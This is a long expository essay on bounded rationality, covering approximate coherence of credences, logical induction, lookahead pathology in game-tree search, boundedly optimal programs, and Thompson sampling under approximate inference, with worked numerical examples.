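Rules that give a coherent agent the same answer can give an incoherent one different answers. Suppose someone gives credence 0.4 to each of three possibilities, that a train will be early, on time or late, and then needs a credence for "not late". Adding the first two credences gives 0.8, while subtracting the third from 1 gives 0.6. De Bona and Staffel advise filling such gaps without adding to the incoherence, and on the absolute measure any answer from 0.6 to 0.8 does this. They extend the idea to new evidence by preferring updating plans that add as little as possible to the sure loss. For coherent agents,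 this is the same as Bayesian updating.

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic argues that if approximately coherent agents keep the ideal updating rule, luck can determine which of them counts as more rational. Suppose two agents have credences about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Over the possible values of θ, agent A's credences follow 1/(1 − θ), which adds up to infinity, and agent B's follow 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which adds up to π. Both totals should be 1, so B is closer to coherence. They toss the coin once and multiply their credence in each value of θ by the probability of the result given that value. If the coin lands heads, A's total becomes exactly 1 and B's becomes π/2, so A is now coherent and B is not. If it lands tails, A's total is still infinite and B is still closer to coherence.

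The reversal depends on leaving out the final rescaling step of Bayesian updating. Babic omits this step because it would erase the incoherence he wants to study. De Bona and Staffel reply that a different updating rule gives coherent credences after the evidence arrives. Babic's example is therefore better evidence against applying only part of the ideal rule to incoherent credences than against reducing incoherence.

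Joshua DiPaolo has a more general worry about keeping parts of the ideal. An agent who always weighs evidence perfectly could safely hold firm when others disagree, but a fallible agent who did the same would preserve its mistakes. DiPaolo says that "there are better and worse ways of being imperfect", and proposes secondary norms for compensating for one's faults. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, adds that some of these faults leave us without an ideal to approximate. People who learn that they are bad at probability should rely more on experts. An ideal agent could not know that it was bad at probability, so there is no ideal agent with the same knowledge to compare them with. This is a problem for requirements that depend on evidence, which coherence does not. Daoust accepts that restricting the thesis to requirements that don't depend on evidence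 might avoid the problem, though this would leave out most Bayesian requirements.

In *Reasoning with heuristics*, Karlan recommends methods that look nothing like the ideal. He mainly argues that people must choose between simple rules and ideal rules carried out badly. One simple rule, Take the Best, compares two options on the most important consideration that separates them and ignores everything else. Karlan cites studies in which it beat six other methods at predicting facts about cities, and beat methods using more information at medical diagnosis. He suggests that extra information confuses limited reasoners, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the city contests were largely computer simulations, where confusion plays no role. Thorstad's point about complex rules fitting accidents in the data may explain the rest.

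Karlan thinks such rules approximate the ideal in their results but not in their method. They are less reliable in unfamiliar settings, whereas valid deduction from true premises works everywhere. He also treats one popular rule, choosing the option one recognises, as mainly a way of guessing. He notes that its reported success at picking stocks has failed to replicate.

### Anna's credences

None of these arguments is quite an application of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, which needs continuous variables and a constraint on them. Daoust builds a model that has both. Anna has credences a in statement A, b in statement B and c in not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that there is a 0.5 chance that both are true. Her distance from the ideal is

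F = (ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²

The first term measures Anna's failure to match the known chance, and the second measures her incoherence. Daoust also assumes that ab + bc + ca = 1, which might reflect a bias or a reluctance to hold many strong opinions. Anna can still be ideal, because credences of about (0.772, 0.648, 0.352) satisfy this constraint and give F = 0.

The theorem concerns ratios like those in the previous section, so Daoust adds a constraint that breaks one of them:

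b(a + b)(ab − 0.5) = 0.2 + (b + c)(b + c − 1)

Without the 0.2, this would be one of the two ideal conditions. Anna's best credences are now about (0.892, 0.701, 0.235), with F ≈ 0.0198, and they also violate the other condition.

The model is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anna cannot keep the other condition. No credences between 0 and 1 satisfy it together with the two constraints, and one solution to the equations would need a credence of about 1.14 in A. A fairer comparison keeps Anna coherent, so that b + c = 1. Her credences are then about (0.833, 0.788, 0.212) and F ≈ 0.0245, about a quarter more than the minimum, so accepting some incoherence does bring her closer to the ideal overall.

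Daoust stipulates the added constraint, and it is hard to think of a bias or a shortage of memory that would produce that equation. He concedes in a note that the theorem's framework does not suit limits on mental resources, such as how many inferences an agent can make, because the framework's constraints apply to the credences themselves.

A more ordinary fault can give a similar result. Suppose Anna cannot change her credence of 0.6 in not-B, but neither of Daoust's constraints applies. Coherence requires b = 0.4, so even if she is certain of A, her credence in A and B together is only 0.4, when the known chance is 0.5. With a = 1, either staying coherent or matching the known chance exactly gives F = 0.01, while setting b = 0.45 breaks both requirements slightly and lowers F to 0.005. This advantage depends on squaring the errors; if we add their absolute sizes instead, staying coherent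 is just as good as compromising. Whether a limited reasoner should give up some coherence can therefore depend on the choice of measure, even when the constraint on the reasoner is plausible.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed a reasoner for uncertainty about mathematics, where coherence is hardest. No program can have coherent credences about every statement of arithmetic while giving credence 1 to everything provable. If one could, we could use it to extend the axioms consistently until they settled every statement, and Gödel and Rosser showed that no program can do this. Their reasoner, called a logical inductor, revises its credences every day and becomes coherent only in the limit.

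A logical inductor's credences are prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and a separate process proves more theorems each day. The traders are computer programs whose daily running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. Their orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot switch from buying to selling at some exact price. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

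This is the Dutch book argument with a limited bookmaker. If the prices of a statement and its negation stayed at 0.2 each, a simple trader could buy both every day and make 60 cents each time. A mistake that lasts only a few days is allowed, since a trader can make only a limited amount from it.

To build such a market, the algorithm adds more traders each day, limits what each can lose and pools their orders, with less weight on later traders. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whichever of the remaining possibilities is true. Roughly, it raises a price when the pool would buy and lowers it when the pool would sell. Because the orders vary continuously with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The permitted gain shrinks fast enough each day that the total stays bounded, so no trader in the pool can exploit the market.

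Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of every statement converges and that the limiting prices are coherent. Prices also come to reflect patterns before proofs are found. If a fast program generates one theorem per day, the price of each day's theorem on that day approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find in time. If no efficient trader can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

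These guarantees give little assurance on any particular day. If the first million days of prices are replaced with arbitrary numbers, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. No program can calculate in general how long to wait until a price is close to its final value. Such a program could be used to separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do. The construction is also far too slow to use in practice because it finds its prices by brute force. Like Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, it needs much more computation than the programs it protects against.

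Later work has reduced the computation required more than it has strengthened the guarantees. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Its agent keeps testing efficiently computable hypotheses that predict certain rewards, and follows those that yield the rewards predicted. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but its guarantees also concern the long run.

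Some less ambitious designs have finite-time guarantees. In the older theory of prediction with expert advice, an algorithm follows N forecasters for T rounds and shifts weight towards those that have done well. If each round's loss is between 0 and 1, the algorithm's total expected loss exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most √(T ln N / 2). With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 186, or less than 0.02 per round. It holds even if the forecasters are incoherent, but if they all predict badly, the algorithm may too.

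## Search under a time limit: deeper lookahead and better programs

Game-playing programs are a clean test of whether closer to the ideal is better, because the ideal, minimax search, is a definite procedure that a program can carry out as far as time allows. Each finished game has a score, which one player, Max, wants to be high and the other, Min, wants to be low. The full procedure follows every line of play to its end and then works backwards. A position where Max is to move gets the highest score among the positions Max can reach in one move, and a position where Min is to move gets the lowest score among those Min can reach. Suppose that if Max goes left, Min can choose between scores of 9 and −5, and if Max goes right, Min can choose between 3 and 1. Min would choose −5 on the left and 1 on the right, so Max should go right.

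A complete search plays perfectly. It starts from finished games, whose scores are exact, and works backward to the current position. Each earlier position gets the highest or lowest score among the positions one move later, depending on whose turn it is, so its score is exact too.

Chess has far too many lines of play to search them all to the end of the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon proposed stopping the search at some depth, estimating the scores there with an evaluation function (which might count the pieces on each side), and working backwards as if the estimates were correct. The limited program then differs from the ideal one only in using estimated scores where the search stops, and searching deeper brings it closer to the ideal.

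Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which searching deeper leads to worse moves, an effect now known as lookahead pathology. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) proved that for an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Beal, who had hoped to show that working backwards reduces errors, called the result "disappointing" (quoted in Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko).

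Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that searching deeper can lead to worse choices, using a simple game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, and the mark on the last square decides who wins. A natural evaluation function counts the 1s that remain. In positions with twelve moves left where one move wins and the other loses, guessing is right half the time. A program that looks one move ahead picks the winning move 63% of the time. If it looks ten moves ahead, it is right only 52% of the time. If it looks eleven moves ahead, it is always right, because the count of 1s then shows exactly who will win.

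### How the errors grow

The mechanism is easiest to see in a game with two moves per position, no draws, and independent values for positions at the same level. Let p be the probability that the player to move can force a win. That player is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win, which has probability p². For p to be the same at every level, it must satisfy

p = 1 − p²

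so p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With any other value at the bottom of a long game, one side would almost always have a forced win.

Suppose the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with a small probability e, independently for each position. The table shows how often a search one level deep misjudges each kind of position. The exact formulas come from *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018).

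| Position of the player to move | Share of positions | What causes a misjudgement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.382 | An error about either move | 1 − (1 − e)² ≈ 2e |
| Won by one move only | 0.472 | An error about the winning move alone | e(1 − e) ≈ e |
| Won by either move | 0.146 | Errors about both moves | e² ≈ 0 |

The average error is 0.382 × 2e + 0.472 × e, or about 1.24e. Most of this error comes from lost positions, because a single mistake about either move makes a lost position look won.

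After one level, the error rate is 2e for lost positions and 0.76e for won ones. A second level brings both to about 1.53e, which is 1.24² × e, and every two further levels multiply the error by the same factor. Ten levels multiply it by about 8.3, so 1% becomes roughly 8%. This first-order calculation ignores terms such as e². Including them gives about 7.5%.

With b moves per position, the same calculation gives a growth factor of b·w/(1 − w), where w is the share of lost positions. Nau's values for w give a factor of about 2.0 for ten moves and 2.7 for 35 moves, a typical number in chess. As the errors accumulate, all moves are increasingly likely to receive the same score, and the program then has to choose at random.

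### Why chess programs gain from depth

If chess worked like this, deep search would be useless. But Nau notes that the most successful chess programs of the time searched as deeply as they could, even when this meant using a faster but less accurate evaluation function.

One difference is that neighbouring chess positions have related values. A player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves. To test this explanation, Nau changed how Pearl's board is set up. Each move in the tree gets +1 or −1 at random, and a final square is marked 1 if the moves leading to it add up to more than zero, so positions that share most of their history have similar values. On this board, with twelve moves left, the program's success rate rises with search depth, from 87% at one move to 98% at ten.

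A first-order calculation suggests why deeper search increases errors in some games and reduces them in others. If s is the share of won positions that have only one winning move, two levels of search multiply the error by 2s. When position values are independent, s is about 0.76, so errors grow with depth. When neighbouring positions have similar values, more won positions can be won by either move, which lowers s, and errors shrink with depth if s drops below one half.

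Another proposed explanation is that evaluations improve near the end of the game, so a deeper search starts from better estimates. But in Pearl's original game, counting squares becomes much more accurate towards the end, and deeper search still does worse. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports Pearl's finding that, for a wide class of evaluation functions, the error has to fall by more than half with each extra level to prevent this. (When there are only two moves, the first-order calculation gives a smaller requirement, about 19% per level.) Pearl had more success explaining the benefit of deeper search by early endings. If some lines of play finish at every level, as they do with checkmate in chess, the search reaches some exact scores and the pathology disappears.

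*Why Minimax Works* (Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) defends a version of the second explanation. In its model, a position's value is a real number, not just a win or a loss, and the evaluation function's errors are the same size at every depth. Each move changes the value only a little, so positions close to an undecided one are nearly undecided too, and a small error can make a win look like a loss. Further down the tree, many positions are so clearly won or lost that the same error makes no difference. Mistakes about who is winning therefore become rarer with depth, which is enough to remove the pathology even without related neighbours. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) adds that the pathology returns if the evaluation function can take only a few values.

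These explanations are compatible, and later work found that several factors matter together. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined real games as well as artificial ones. According to a summary by Zuckerman and colleagues, pathology is more likely when positions have many moves, when the evaluation function takes few values, and when neighbouring positions are unalike. Chess endgames were not pathological overall, but 5.5% to 9.2% of their positions were. In the African board game kalah, the pathology occurred throughout the game when enough moves were available.

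An error in a score also matters only if it changes which move the program chooses. In endgames with a king and rook against a king, Sadikov and colleagues found that deeper search could make the scores less accurate while improving the choice of move. The errors were similar for all positions at the bottom of the search, so they mostly did not change the ranking of the moves.

Other kinds of search can have the same problem. Monte-Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, explores promising moves more often than others and scores each position by the average result of the lines it has tried. A standard version is guaranteed to find the best move eventually, but Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that more search can lead to worse moves before it leads to better ones. They built artificial games 50 moves deep in which one move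 always preserved a won position, and varied the chance that each alternative would lose it. When every alternative lost, more search led to worse moves under all the settings they tried. When each alternative had only a 50% chance of losing, the effect almost vanished.

They also proved that, in the most unforgiving games, a program that explores too evenly can show the pathology even with a perfect evaluation function. Far enough down the tree, winning positions are about equally common after a good move and after a bad one, so averages over the whole tree hide the difference. They found that 40–50% of the positions in their chess sample were nearly this unforgiving, but did not show that the pathology occurs in chess, where difficulty varies from position to position.

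### Choosing what to compute

Minimax takes the highest or lowest score even when the scores are only estimates, as if they were exact. That rule is right for exact scores, but another may be better for estimates. This resembles the second-best problem, although Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem requires smoothly varying quantities, which wins and losses are not.

Zuckerman and colleagues designed a program that tracks the likely error in each score and uses the direct evaluation of a position whenever it is more reliable than searching below it. Suppose direct evaluations are wrong 10% of the time. If a position looks lost because both of its moves look bad, the score from searching has a 19% chance of error, so the program uses the direct evaluation instead. In eleven-move versions of Pearl's game with a 20% error rate, the new program made over 20% more correct choices than minimax at a depth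 of seven. It also won more games at every depth tested in a simplified form of kalah.

Chess programs save a great deal of time by skipping positions that cannot affect the result, but this program must visit those positions to calculate its errors. In games without pathology, minimax can use the saved time to search deeper. The error calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an evaluation function that misjudges one position will often misjudge the next. An earlier alternative from Nau, which treats scores as probabilities of winning, chose correctly far more often than minimax in pathological games but won only slightly more games against it in a 3,200-game tournament.

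A more ambitious idea is metalevel rationality, in which the agent works out which computations are worth running for every decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1971 as "type II rationality". A metalevel-rational chess program would examine whichever lines of play lead it to the best move before its time runs out. But finding those lines takes time too, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) points out that deciding how much time to spend on it raises the same question, and so on without end. In practice, researchers use quick approximations, such as rules for when to stop searching. Russell and Subramanian accept that these can be useful but see no reason to think they are optimal.

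### The best program for a mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose the best program for the machine in advance, so the agent does not have to optimise its own thinking. They prove that one can construct such boundedly optimal programs for a simple machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision rules. Each rule takes a known time and gives an answer of known quality. When time runs out, the machine acts on the best answer it has.

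Their example has three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The table gives the expected quality of the answer when the deadline is known and when it is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds.

| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 8 seconds | Random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
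| 7-second rule | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The 7-second rule is closest to perfect, but it is the best choice only when the machine will certainly have time to finish it. When the deadline is known, the best program is always the single best rule that can finish in time. A sequence of rules can do better than any single rule when the deadline is random, although here it only ties with the 5-second rule.

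A sequence does win in their larger example, a simulated machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and if the machine has no answer by then, it rejects the current letter. The designer has 40 neural networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for one second, 93% for three, and almost 100% for forty. The 40-second network is the most accurate, but if letters arrive every ten seconds on average, it will hardly ever finish before the next one arrives.

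In a sequence of networks, a quick network supplies an answer in case the next letter comes early, and slower ones improve on it if there is time. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. These figures come from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve, and the designer knew the distribution of arrival times.

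### A program that needs a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is a demanding standard, since a slightly different processor might have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser one, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the worst result that program l achieves on machine M in environments of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine running k times as fast. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

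V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Once problems are complex enough, the program can match any rival if it runs on a machine k times as fast as the rival's. Computer scientists similarly ignore constant factors in running time when they call a sorting method optimal.

The looser standard allows a universal program that works for any deadline. It runs a program designed for a deadline of 1 second, then one designed for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best answer. If the real deadline is t seconds, the first program designed for at least t seconds has a design time below 2t. That program and all the earlier ones together take less than twice its design time, so less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, they finish before the deadline. If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal, their own constants multiply the 4. To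 stop, the universal program also needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target for how good the answer must be.

A factor of four matters to someone who cannot buy a faster machine, even though it is small by the standards of computer science. With the three rules above, the universal program runs the 2-second rule twice and then the 7-second rule, finishing 11 seconds after it starts. If the deadline falls at random in the first 10 seconds, the universal program is worth 0.16 on the original machine and about 0.55 on the faster one. The best program is worth 0.25 on the original machine, so the universal program can meet the guarantee and still lose more than a third of the value attainable there.

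### Is the best program worth looking for?

Russell and Subramanian believe, but have not proved, that calculatively rational designs may be poor starting points for finding the best limited program. The evidence from games is mixed. Minimax is calculatively rational because it finds the right move if it runs to the end. In Pearl's game, minimax cut off at ten moves does little better than guessing. In chess, however, depth-limited minimax on a fast computer was good enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion in 1997.

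The main objection to their alternative is that finding the best program is hard. It was easy for the mail sorter because the programs were only sequences of ready-made networks. Once the designer puts the networks in order of quality, there are about a trillion possible sequences, and a standard method finds the best in roughly 1.3 million steps. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve when there are many more programs to choose from.

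The designer is also a limited agent, so the designer, instead of the machine, now has to decide how long to think. Having the designer do the search still helps when a machine will make the same kind of decision many times, because the designer searches only once and a mail sorter, for example, handles thousands of letters a day. It helps much less when the environment keeps changing, or when the agent learns and its best program changes with what it has learned.

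## Learning with approximate inference

An agent that learns from data often fits a probabilistic model to past observations, then uses the model to work out the probabilities of things it has not observed, which is called inference. An ideal agent would find the true model and do the inference exactly. If exact inference takes too long and the agent has to approximate it, a deliberately wrong model can give better predictions than the true one.

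Suppose three friends, Ann, Ben and Cal, each support one of two football teams and tend to agree. The model gives each combination of loyalties a weight, which starts at 1 and triples for every pair who agree. The two combinations in which everyone agrees have a weight of 27 each, and the other six have a weight of 3 each, for a total of 72. The combinations in which Ann and Ben agree have a total weight of 60, so the probability that they agree is 60/72, or 83%.

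Exact inference of this kind adds up the weights of every combination, and with 64 people there are about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations. A fast method exists for networks without loops, but nobody knows one that works for every network. Belief propagation, a popular approximation, has each node repeatedly send its neighbours a summary of the information from the rest of the network. It is exact when there are no loops. For the three friends, it gives Ann and Ben a 75% chance of agreeing, because it misses their indirect influence on each other through Cal.

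Belief propagation may also give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. If each agreement divides the weight by 4 instead, it gives every pair of friends an 80% chance of disagreeing. No joint distribution over the three friends' teams could produce this, because with two teams at most two of the three pairs can disagree at once.

### Fitting the wrong model on purpose

With enough data, a designer could learn that the true factor in the friends example is 3. But belief propagation would still give 75%, even though the rate of agreement in the data is 83%. If the designer sets the factor to 5 instead, the error in the model cancels the error in the inference, and belief propagation gives 5/6, or 83%.

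New evidence can upset this balance. Finding out which team Ann supports breaks the loop, so belief propagation then gives the exact answer for whichever model it uses. With a factor of 3, it correctly gives an 83% chance that Ben supports Ann's team, but with a factor of 5 it gives 93%. The goal is therefore not separable, because the best value for the model depends on the errors in the inference, and those errors depend on the evidence.

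Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, analysed this effect for large networks. Each node s has a hidden label, which determines the distribution of a quantity Z_s. The agent first fits a model to past data about the labels. It then receives a noisy reading for each node in a new case,

Y_s = aZ_s + √(1 − a²) · W_s

where W_s is random noise and a runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect reading). The aim is to estimate Z with the smallest average squared error.

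Let A(θ) be the logarithm of the total weight of all combinations under parameters θ. Its gradient ∇A(θ) gives the exact probabilities for each node and each linked pair, but A takes too long to compute. Wainwright replaces it with an easier convex function B, whose gradient gives approximate probabilities, and uses B for both fitting and prediction. With unlimited data, the fitted parameters θ̂ satisfy

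∇B(θ̂) = μ* = ∇A(θ*)

where θ* is the true model and μ* holds the true frequencies. Statisticians call this way of fitting inconsistent, because θ̂ generally differs from θ* however much data there is. When a = 0, the new readings are worthless and the best prediction depends only on μ*, so the wrong model with approximate inference does exactly as well as the ideal. The true model with approximate inference gives ∇B(θ*), which generally differs from μ*.

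For two possible labels and N nodes, Wainwright proves that the matched method's squared error exceeds the ideal's by at most the expected value of

min(1, L‖γ‖/√N) · √(Σ_s |g₁(Y_s) − g₀(Y_s)|⁴ / N)

Here γ is the amount by which the new readings shift the parameters, and L is the largest difference between how strongly exact and approximate inference respond to such a shift. The terms g₁ and g₀ are the estimates of Z_s given that the label is 1 or 0, respectively. The extra error disappears at both extremes, because γ goes to zero as the readings approach pure noise, and g₁ and g₀ both approach the reading itself as the readings approach perfection.

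Wainwright tested the method on a grid of 64 nodes with fairly strong links, using a convex variant of belief propagation. Up to a ≈ 0.40, approximate inference gave worse predictions with the true model than with the wrong one. Above that, the true model was only slightly better. The measured losses were far smaller than the bound allows.

The choice of approximation can matter more than the choice of parameters. Even with parameters fitted to match it, ordinary belief propagation had up to 50% more error than the ideal when the links were strong, and sometimes did worse than ignoring the links. *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations* (Heinemann and Globerson, 2012) found a related limit: ordinary belief propagation corresponds to a function that need not be convex, and there are frequencies that no parameters can make it reproduce reliably. Under the paper's condition, if both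 labels are equally common on an 8 × 8 grid, these include any case where every neighbouring pair agrees more than 70% of the time.

Matching is not always better in practice, either. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) cites a theoretical analysis in which Kulesza and Pereira showed that learning can fail even when the approximate inference has strong guarantees, and argued for choosing compatible learning and inference methods. But it also cites experiments from 2008 in which models trained with exact inference did better than models trained with approximate inference.

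### The direction of an error

In Wainwright's problem, the agent's predictions do not affect the data it receives. An agent that chooses actions also chooses what it learns about, so an error in its beliefs can prevent it from getting the evidence that would correct its choices. Whether this happens depends on the direction of the error as well as its size.

The usual measure of the distance between exact probabilities P and approximate ones Q is the KL divergence,

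KL(P, Q) = Σ p · log(p/q)

with natural logarithms. KL divergence belongs to a wider family, the alpha-divergences:

D_α(P, Q) = (1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes KL(P, Q), and as α approaches 0, it becomes KL(Q, P). The table applies it to an agent's beliefs about whether option A or B is better.

| Exact belief | Approximation | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
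|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 100% A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.17 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 100% A | 90% A, 10% B | ∞ | ∞ | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The approximation in the top row ignores an option that may well be the better one, while the one in the bottom row keeps considering an option that is certainly worse. A limit on KL(P, Q) rules out the top error but allows the bottom one, and a limit on KL(Q, P) does the reverse. With α strictly between 0 and 1, the divergence is finite for both errors. Variational inference, a common approximate method, searches for the Q that minimises KL(Q, P), so it tends to ignore options.

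### Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In Thompson sampling, a popular way to choose, the agent draws one possible set of average rewards at random from its beliefs and takes the option that is best in that draw. If it thinks an option has a 10% chance of being the best, it takes that option 10% of the time, so it explores less as it learns more.

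Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best option. With exact inference and standard assumptions, the regret of Thompson sampling after T choices grows no faster than √T. This limit grows only tenfold when the number of choices grows a hundredfold, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. If regret grows linearly with T, the average loss does not.

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) explains why exact sampling works so well. Let f be the true reward function, g the sampled one, x* the best option and x the option chosen. The regret of one choice is

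f(x*) − f(x) = [f(x*) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)]

Given the data so far, f and g have the same distribution, and x is the best option under g just as x* is under f, so the first bracket is zero on average. The second bracket shrinks as the agent learns about the options it takes. With approximate beliefs, f and g have different distributions, and the first bracket need not be zero on average.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that even a small constant inference error can make regret linear. For example, suppose a café sells coffee with or without syrup. A customer does not know how good the coffee is, and thinks syrup has a 90% chance of making it worse by 0.1 and a 10% chance of making it better by 0.1. In fact, syrup makes it better.

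With exact Thompson sampling, the customer tries syrup about one day in ten at first, and soon learns the truth. Suppose instead that the customer's approximate beliefs leave out the 10% possibility. The error KL(Q, P) is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, but the customer orders plain coffee every day, which gives no information about the syrup. The exact belief therefore stays at 90%, the error stays at 0.105, and the customer loses 0.1 every day.

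An error in the other direction also causes linear regret. Suppose the evidence makes it almost certain that syrup is better, but the customer's approximate beliefs still give plain coffee a 10% chance of being better. KL(P, Q) is again about 0.105. The customer orders plain coffee one day in ten and loses 0.01 a day on average. In general, if KL(P, Q) can be as large as ε, the agent may choose the wrong option with probability 1 − e^(−ε) every time.

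Phan and colleagues show that a little forced exploration restores sublinear regret when the error is bounded in D_α with α ≤ 0, which includes KL(Q, P). For example, the customer could choose at random on day t with probability 1/t. The expected number of random choices grows without limit, so the customer eventually learns that syrup is better. As the exact belief approaches certainty, KL(Q, P) goes to infinity for any approximation that keeps giving plain coffee a fixed chance of being better, as in the bottom row of the table. So an approximation that keeps this error below a fixed bound, however large, must eventually favour syrup too.

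When the limit is on D_α with α > 0, forced exploration does not restore the guarantee. The customer may already have all the evidence needed and still order plain coffee one day in ten. Even for α ≤ 0, forced exploration can take a long time to help. If the customer chooses at random with probability 1/t on day t, they make only about ten random choices in the first 10,000 days, or 27 years, and the theorem gives no rate for the fall in average loss.

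Simulations with two options support this explanation. Phan and colleagues made the agent's beliefs either too spread out or too narrow, and both changes increased regret over 100 choices. They then used exact Thompson sampling to gather the data, while the agent made its choices using the approximate beliefs. This greatly reduced regret when the beliefs were too narrow but made little difference when they were too spread out. Forced exploration likewise helped only when the beliefs were too narrow. It also helped variational inference in a problem with 50 options.

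### Approximations that keep their guarantees

Linear regret can still be small. In the café, the customer who never tries syrup loses 0.1 a day if syrup is better, but initially gave that only a 10% chance. Averaged over those initial beliefs, the loss is 0.01 a day, so a small error does little harm on average.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, prove an average-case guarantee of this kind for agents that use a learned model to predict outcomes, such as whether a reader will click on a news article. The model generates the outcomes the agent has not seen, and the agent then chooses what would be best if these were real. If p is the model and p* is a perfect one, then with K options the average regret per choice is at most

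√(K · H / 2T) + √(2(ℓ(p) − ℓ(p*)))

Here H measures the initial uncertainty about which choices are best, and ℓ is the total prediction loss. The first term shrinks as the number of choices grows. Better prediction reduces the second term, but more choices do not.

The guarantee requires very accurate prediction because ℓ adds up the loss over every option and every choice. The experiments had 10 options and 500 choices, or 5,000 predictions. If each prediction had an excess loss of 0.0001, the second term would be 1, which is the largest possible regret when rewards are between 0 and 1. In practice, the method beat the alternatives tested, and models that predicted better had lower regret.

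An agent with an accurate predictor can still choose badly. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* that an agent can have linear regret if it samples only the next outcome of each option and takes the option with the best sample. Suppose it knows that one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. The worse option has the better sample 20% of the time, and the samples tie 50% of the time. If the agent breaks ties at random, it takes the worse option 45% of the time, however long it runs. If it instead generates a long series of outcomes for each option and compares the averages, it will nearly always choose the better option.

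Limiting the error in both directions also preserves the usual growth rate of the regret bound. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study problems in which the average reward is a weighted sum of d features of the chosen option. They limit one divergence with α above 1 and another with α below 0, which rules out both errors in the table. The regret bound then still grows like √T even if the limit is large, and only its constants get worse, sometimes by a lot. With a limit of 1 on D₂ and normally distributed beliefs, one factor rises from about 6 to about 119. Regret in their simulations changed much less.

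Another approach makes the error shrink as data accumulates. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists several approximate samplers with competitive regret bounds, including Langevin methods, which reach a sample through many small random steps. Huang and colleagues note that the error of Langevin methods can vanish over time, whereas variational inference may have a permanent bias.

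Designers can also have good reason to depart from exact beliefs. For linear problems, *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) studies agents that deliberately give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, which leaves them more uncertain. Giving the data 1/d of its normal weight matches the best known regret bound for Thompson sampling, which grows like d^(3/2)·√T, ignoring logarithms. This bound holds for every possible truth. When regret is instead averaged over the agent's initial beliefs, exact Thompson sampling already achieves the best possible rate.

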